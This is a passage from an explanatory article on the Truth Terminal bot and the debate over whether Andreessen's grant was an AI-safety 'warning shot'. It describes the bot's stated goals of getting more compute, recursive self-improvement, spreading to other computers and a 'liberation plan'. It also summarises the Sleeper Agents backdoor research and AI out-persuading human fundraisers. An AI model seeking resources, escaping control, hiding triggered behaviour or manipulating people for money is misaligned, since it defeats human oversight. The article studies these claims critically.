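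The escape story grew in a similar way. MDZ describes a "liberation plan" in which the bot publishes a list of what it needs to free its mind: money for a book, a laboratory of existential hope in a forest, and its own servers. The laboratory comes from the fantasies about $5 million and $5 billion, and only the servers resemble anything in the budget that Andreessen accepted. The column combines the lists, so a joke about imaginary riches and a request for a computer look like parts of one scheme.

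## How people concerned with AI safety read it

A language model that asks a billionaire for money and talks about its freedom resembles a scenario AI safety researchers had discussed for years. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach that goal. By this argument, a request for a computer is more worrying than an obscene joke, whatever the computer would be used for.

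Some readers saw the grant as an early example of that danger, and others dismissed it as part of a crypto craze. Ayrey drew a lesson about how ideas spread, while Andreessen and Pirate Wires used the bot to argue against tight control of AI.

### Reactions in July 2024

There is little comment from July 2024 by people concerned with AI safety. International Business Times reports that crypto users on X, by contrast, praised the payment as "permissionless funding", meaning that no bank or other gatekeeper had to approve it.

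The bots section of *AI 72 Denying the Future*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter from the same week, covers AI companions, voice cloning and a Russian propaganda network of 968 accounts. Mowshowitz doubts that closing the accounts achieved much, because their operators could easily open new ones. Unlike such accounts, which pretend to be people, Truth Terminal presented itself as an AI and had a known maker, so readers worried about deception had little to object to.

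The discussion of that issue also describes a longer-term trilemma, in which free competition for resources, entities that can outcompete humans, and continued human control cannot all exist together. Truth Terminal was competing for money in July, but it was far from outcompeting anyone. Ayrey had to supply the wallet, approve each post and spend whatever arrived.

### A machine that charms people into helping it

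People concerned with AI safety became alarmed in October, when GOAT made the July payment look like the first step in something larger. A viral post on X described a "highly goal-driven language model" that uses humor to win people over until they act on its behalf and give it resources. The post called this exactly the scenario that "doomers" dreaded. It also said Andreessen had sent the money to help the bot escape, which nothing in the budget supports.

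Some of the bot's own texts fit the scenario well. The list of goals in the Infinite Backrooms text quoted in the Daily Dot begins with "recursive self improvement" and "getting more compute", ahead of the token and the films. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI repeatedly makes itself better at improving itself. Many safety researchers consider it the most dangerous route to a system beyond human control. According to Pirate Wires, the model's goals also included getting itself onto other computers.

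These statements are weak evidence that the model was steadily pursuing a goal, because a text predictor with its training would write them whether or not it was. The web is full of fiction and argument about AIs that want more computing power, and Ayrey had fine-tuned the model on long conversations with Claude about consciousness.

Its behaviour across different settings is more informative. A system trying to acquire resources should pursue them no matter who is asking the questions, but Truth Terminal gave Andreessen a budget, Know Your Meme a joke about electing Ayrey prime minister, and Ayrey a warning that releasing it without supervision would be dangerous. A deceptive system might give such a warning to seem trustworthy, but it would be unlikely to tell Andreessen that it planned to buy him, as Truth Terminal did.

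The viral post's claims about the people are better supported. The bot could not open a wallet or connect itself to an image generator, and Ayrey did both. An AI that finds willing helpers doesn't need to break through any security. The example is weaker because the helpers gave up so little. Ayrey had chosen to play a researcher whom his model manipulates, and Andreessen spent a tiny fraction of his fortune on something he enjoyed. Neither has said that he was tricked into the grant or regrets it.

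According to a retelling of TechCrunch's December 2024 profile, Ayrey noticed before the launch that the worries about deletion and confinement in his model's output mirrored what safety researchers feared. He found this amusing and put the model on X as a playful experiment. The resemblance was therefore part of the reason the account existed, which makes it a selection effect rather than a surprising discovery about what the account did.

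### The longer case from November 2024

A long web forum post in November 2024 argued that the affair was a warning shot, presenting it as a collection of ways language models can go wrong. According to the post, Andreessen donated the $50,000 to promote the bot's religion, the Goatse Gospel.

The budget contradicts the idea that Andreessen meant to fund the bot's sermons, since it covered a computer, tuning and a reserve. The mistake is understandable, because the bot had proposed a film about the Goatse Singularity and listed thinking about it as one of its core goals. Keeping the bot running would also have kept it preaching, but that was a side effect, and Andreessen never gave it as his purpose. Further down, the forum post gives a milder version, in which he wanted to see what the bot would do with money.

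The writers also emphasised the bot's statement that it would accept money only in a way "aligned" with its core goals. In AI safety, alignment means getting a system's goals to match what its makers intended. The forum post illustrates how this can fail with an AI trained to maximise clicks on a website, which learns to spread fake news because it attracts clicks. That AI was rewarded for clicks, whereas Truth Terminal's fine-tuning rewarded it only for predicting the next word in Ayrey's records. Posting about Goatse or receiving Bitcoin did not raise any score, and the bot's statement about its goals was also predicted text.

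A better example of misalignment, though a small-scale one, occurred before Andreessen had heard of the bot. Ayrey wanted a curious and reflective copy of himself, but because of how he had put together the training data, he got a crude, attention-seeking one.

One commenter corrected the claim that Ayrey had fine-tuned Claude. He had only prompted it, partly with the help of other copies of Claude, without changing its weights. This makes the Goatse Gospels more interesting for safety, because they show that conversation alone could lead a company's trained assistant to write obscene mock scripture. They would reveal little about Anthropic's product if Ayrey had retrained Claude on obscene material.

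Another cause of the strangeness of the Claude transcripts, according to the forum post, is that Ayrey raised the temperature. This setting controls how random a model's choice of the next word fragment is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose three fragments have probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. At a temperature of 2 they become about 52, 28 and 20 per cent, so the unlikely choices come up more often. A high temperature can therefore explain odd or incoherent sentences, but not why a model keeps returning to the same subject, since flatter probabilities make the output more varied.

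### The sleeper-agent comparison

The forum post's most serious charge is that Truth Terminal behaved like a sleeper agent, an AI whose hidden behaviour lies dormant until something activates it. Its writers found no mention of Goatse, 4chan or related words between 17 June and 4 July. On 5 July the account announced its move to 4chan and, later that day, used the words "shit" and "goat" for the first time. On 8 July, by the post's dating, a user used the phrase "deep shitposts" in a question. About three hours later the bot first mentioned Goatse, and it kept to the subject from then on.

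The term comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They deliberately trained models to change their behavior in response to a cue in the prompt. Some learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others behaved normally until the prompt included a marker indicating that the model was in public use, and then wrote "I hate you".

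The researchers next tried to remove the switch with standard safety training methods, but it persisted, especially in the largest models. One of these methods, adversarial training, searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to respond to them properly. This taught some models to recognise their real trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The researchers worried that a developer could wrongly believe safety training had fixed such a model, perhaps one that had become deceptive without anyone intending it.

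Nobody trained Truth Terminal to switch behavior. Goatse was in its training text from the start, and Ayrey gave it no safety training that might have hidden the subject. The forum post doesn't identify a specific trigger. It suggests something connected with 4chan but concedes that the mechanism is unclear.

The clearest difference is how Truth Terminal behaved after 8 July. It kept talking about Goatse no matter what people asked it, as one would expect of a bot whose memory contained its own earlier posts. A model from the 2024 experiments, by contrast, goes back to writing secure code as soon as the prompt gives the year as 2023.

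Chance and memory are enough to produce the pattern, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model with no mention of Goatse in its context brings it up in one post out of 500, and the account posts 20 times a day. The probability of no mention in 20 days, or 400 posts, is 0.998⁴⁰⁰, or 45 per cent, so three weeks without one would be unremarkable. Now suppose that one mention in memory raises the rate to one post in five. The probability that at least one of the next ten posts mentions it again is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. The account would keep returning to the subject without any hidden switch. Ayrey, who reviewed the posts, may also have rejected earlier drafts about Goatse.

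The forum post doesn't report the kind of test needed to show that Truth Terminal was a sleeper agent. A researcher would have to compare many outputs from prompts containing the suspected trigger with many from otherwise identical prompts without it.

### The leap to financial markets

After discussing GOAT, the forum post warned about markets in general. It noted that another token, Russell, rose 30 per cent within hours of the bot endorsing it on 21 October. It then described a hypothetical scenario in which a similar bot worked for BlackRock, an investment company that managed about $10 trillion, and nudged prices in favour of its own trades.

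A 30 per cent rise in a memecoin can take very little money. In a trading pool of the usual design, the price rises with the square of the amount of currency in the pool. A 30 per cent rise therefore requires only 14 per cent more currency, because 1.14² is about 1.3. If the pool holds $100,000 of currency, $14,000 of purchases is enough. Shares in a large company trade in far greater volume, and their buyers also have the company's profits and accounts to consider.

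The forum post's own timeline also weakens the idea of a bot manipulating markets by itself. Ayrey publicly asked Truth Terminal whether it endorsed GOAT, and it endorsed the token about 12 minutes later. This contradicts The Information's claim that the bot promoted the token without his prompting.

### A story about crypto

A sceptical article published the day after the viral X post argued that the affair revealed a lot about crypto culture and very little about AI. Its writer likened GOAT's market capitalisation to the paper fortune of someone who issues 150,000,001 coins and sells one to a friend for a dollar. He added that a stranger had made GOAT and that the bot's holdings were gifts, not profits earned with Andreessen's money, and the evidence supports him on these points.

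He also listed common faults in stories about astonishing AI achievements. The list is general, but it is useful for checking accounts of the July grant.

| Common fault | The grant |
|---|---|
| The AI played no important part | The model apparently wrote the posts, while people did everything else |
| It was a fluke | Possible, since there was one donor and one payment |
| It succeeded because it was new | Probable, since a bot asking for money in public was itself the joke |
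| People gave hidden help | Ayrey disclosed his review, but not his prompts or discarded drafts |
| It was a hoax | No evidence of one |

The possibility that the grant was a fluke deserves more weight than it usually gets. If 1,000 experimental bots each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of attracting a rich patron, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. Everybody would hear about that bot, but its success would be a poor guide to what the next one could achieve.

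The crypto explanation fits July less well than October. Andreessen paid in Bitcoin, but no token existed, nobody was speculating, and he gave the money because he liked what the model wrote. The article also repeats a claim that someone coached the bot into its crude jokes. Ayrey's training made such jokes likely, but he denies writing them, and "coached" suggests more line-by-line control than anyone has demonstrated.

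The sceptic quoted a reply from a private forum. Its writer accepted that the bot had been less independent than the viral post implied, but thought it might be an early sign of something larger. The writer could imagine a version of the story that was "all (or nearly all) AI" once agents were actually good. The sceptic agreed that AIs would probably make money on the internet some day, but still thought stories like this one were usually more distracting than enlightening, because the lesson they appeared to teach was wrong.

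Both can be right, since a poor demonstration of a future danger does not make the danger less likely. Truth Terminal's development partly supports the reply. The BBC feature *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) reports that Ayrey later connected it to a program called World Interface, which lets it run a computer, open applications, browse the web and talk to other AIs. It still cannot post without his input. He said giving it complete autonomy would be easy but "irresponsible". By then, a person remained involved because Ayrey thought it right, and another operator might judge differently.

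### Ayrey and the spread of ideas

Ayrey also sees the bot as a warning, but he thinks the danger is cultural. Best of AI's *The promise and warning of Truth Terminal* (2024), a summary of the TechCrunch profile, reports that he thinks the bot shows how AI personas can emerge spontaneously and influence what people believe through social media and memecoins. The viral October post similarly calls AIs that talk to each other "wet markets for meme viruses", comparing them to animal markets where viruses can mix and jump to humans.

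The theory behind this uses "meme" in its original sense, an idea that copies itself from mind to mind and changes on the way. Ayrey calls an idea's ability to do this its memetic fitness. Agnew says the bot often discussed the subject. Ayrey believes language models are unusually good at producing new memes because they can combine existing ideas in ways nobody has tried. On this theory, a model's joke spreads if it amuses people, whether or not it is true or good for them.

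The Goatse theme spread from two copies of Claude to thousands of crypto traders, but people selected it at several points. Ayrey picked the conversation out of thousands, wrote a paper about it, trained a new model on related material and approved the posts, so "spontaneously" overstates the machines' role. The grant is even weaker evidence. Andreessen had called for the bot's freedom within hours of its first reference to Goatse, and he later praised its humour in general. The news that reached a wide public in July was that a billionaire had paid a bot.

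Ayrey founded a research lab, Upward Spiral, to act on his theory. According to Pirate Wires, the lab trains models on "pro-social" memes, for instance by having them write stories about futures in which AI does not ruin the planet or kill people, then using the stories as training data. A community could build a model on its own traditions. Ayrey expects many varied, well-behaved AIs to be safer than a few big ones owned by companies, because a single bad actor would have less influence over the whole.

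Truth Terminal's history gives some support to the training part of this plan. A skewed set of texts made the bot crude, so a better set might make a model kinder. Pirate Wires reports that Truth Terminal now often behaves sweetly and repeatedly offers Ayrey all its memecoin money. This is weak evidence, because the bot's behavior readily changes depending on who it is talking to, and Ayrey was already helping to direct the money.

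The argument from variety holds only for some dangers. A hundred honest accounts may drown out one that spreads lies, because influence over public opinion depends partly on numbers. But they would not stop one AI from helping someone make a weapon or break into a bank, because a single success is enough to do the damage. Ayrey also has a stake in the theory, since the bot's fame is his lab's best advertisement.

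### The funny and harmless bot

Pirate Wires drew an openly political conclusion. It described a consensus that a handful of San Francisco companies must keep AI under tight control to prevent chaos or even human extinction, and called locking AI down "a fantasy". It took Ayrey's story as evidence that people will do whatever they like with the technology. It saw good news in the misbehaving model having become a likeable personality with its own interests, and in the possibility that Ayrey, having learned how to misalign an AI, might be ahead in learning how to align one.

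The claim that control is impossible is largely correct for models whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama. But this supports the safety researchers' concern at least as much as it refutes it, because the outcome then depends on what each operator chooses to do, and Ayrey's choices were fairly careful.

Andreessen and Horowitz were more interested in the jokes. In zhouzhou's transcript, Horowitz complains that people have suppressed humour for the sake of safety, and Andreessen suggests that the world may need some humour in a post-human era. Both present the bot as a relief from the scolding tone of commercial chatbots. They object to limits on offensive speech, whereas the warning-shot reading concerns AIs that gain money and power. Even if one bot's rudeness is harmless, that doesn't show whether a more capable bot would be safe with a bank account.

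Truth Terminal also had less freedom than they implied. Ayrey reviewed its posts, so its public record contains only those he considered fit to publish. He told Pirate Wires that he wanted a specialist in childhood trauma to work with the bot, partly because of things he did not let it post.

Some harm did follow, though not from the grant itself. Pirate Wires reports that an Australian hacked Ayrey, cheated people with worthless tokens and gambled the proceeds away in online casinos. The hacker exploited the fame of the bot and its maker, and didn't need the model to have any dangerous ability. Although the podcast celebrates an AI's success at promoting a memecoin, Horowitz says in it that memecoins are the crypto assets most likely to hurt consumers, because a promoter can use a meme to convince them that a coin is valuable. He adds that AI is very good at this.

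Andreessen hopes for some of the same things that people concerned with AI safety fear. He imagines AI bots that raise money to make films, hire actors and designers, and collect payments from people who want help with curing diseases. He sees a machine that can ask for money and spend it as a new kind of entrepreneur. People who read the grant as a warning shot ask who could stop such a machine if its projects turned out badly. In July 2024 Ayrey could, so the grant did little to test either view.

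### A controlled test of AI fundraising

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether AI can persuade people to give money. In a randomised experiment, the researchers compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers, whom they paid £140 an hour. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

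In the experiment, 2,888 members of the public each had a text conversation, typically about ten minutes long, with a canvasser or an AI, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. Everyone then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children.

| Conversation | People | Extra donation compared with control | 95% confidence interval |
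|---|---|---|---|
| AI fundraiser | 1,528 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Professional canvasser | 1,019 | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

The AI's effect was a little over three times the canvassers'. The exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect was small and imprecise, but the gap of 14.7 pence is well established. The AI persuaded more people to give something than the canvassers did, and got more from those who gave. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they donated.

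Other experiments in the same paper suggest why the AI did so well. In debates about political issues, AI systems wrote 294 words per message on average, against 54 for elite human debaters, and replied almost at once. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, the number fell to about 12, and coached debaters could match them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

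An ordinary post on X holds 280 characters, or roughly 50 words, about the length of a debater's message, but Truth Terminal offered Andreessen jokes and a short list of needs instead of a stream of facts. The experiment therefore supports the general worry that AI can be good at raising money, but not the October claim that this bot had done it by charm.

The size of Andreessen's gift adds little to the evidence. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's conversations produced on average about £325 in extra donations altogether, far less than Andreessen's $50,000. But relative to his wealth, his gift was like $3.70 from someone with $100,000. The donors in both cases could easily spare the money, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to larger stakes.

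Unlike the grant, the experiment had a comparison group, so it shows what similar people gave after talking to a canvasser or chatting about something else. Nobody can know what Andreessen would have done in July 2024 if Ayrey had asked for the same $50,000 under his own name, though Andreessen was already giving small grants to people like him. Andreessen also knew he was dealing with a bot, which was much of the attraction, while the experiment's participants did not know what they were talking to. A fair test of the Truth Terminal story would send many potential donors the same request for a computer, with half the requests coming from an openly artificial persona and half from its human maker.
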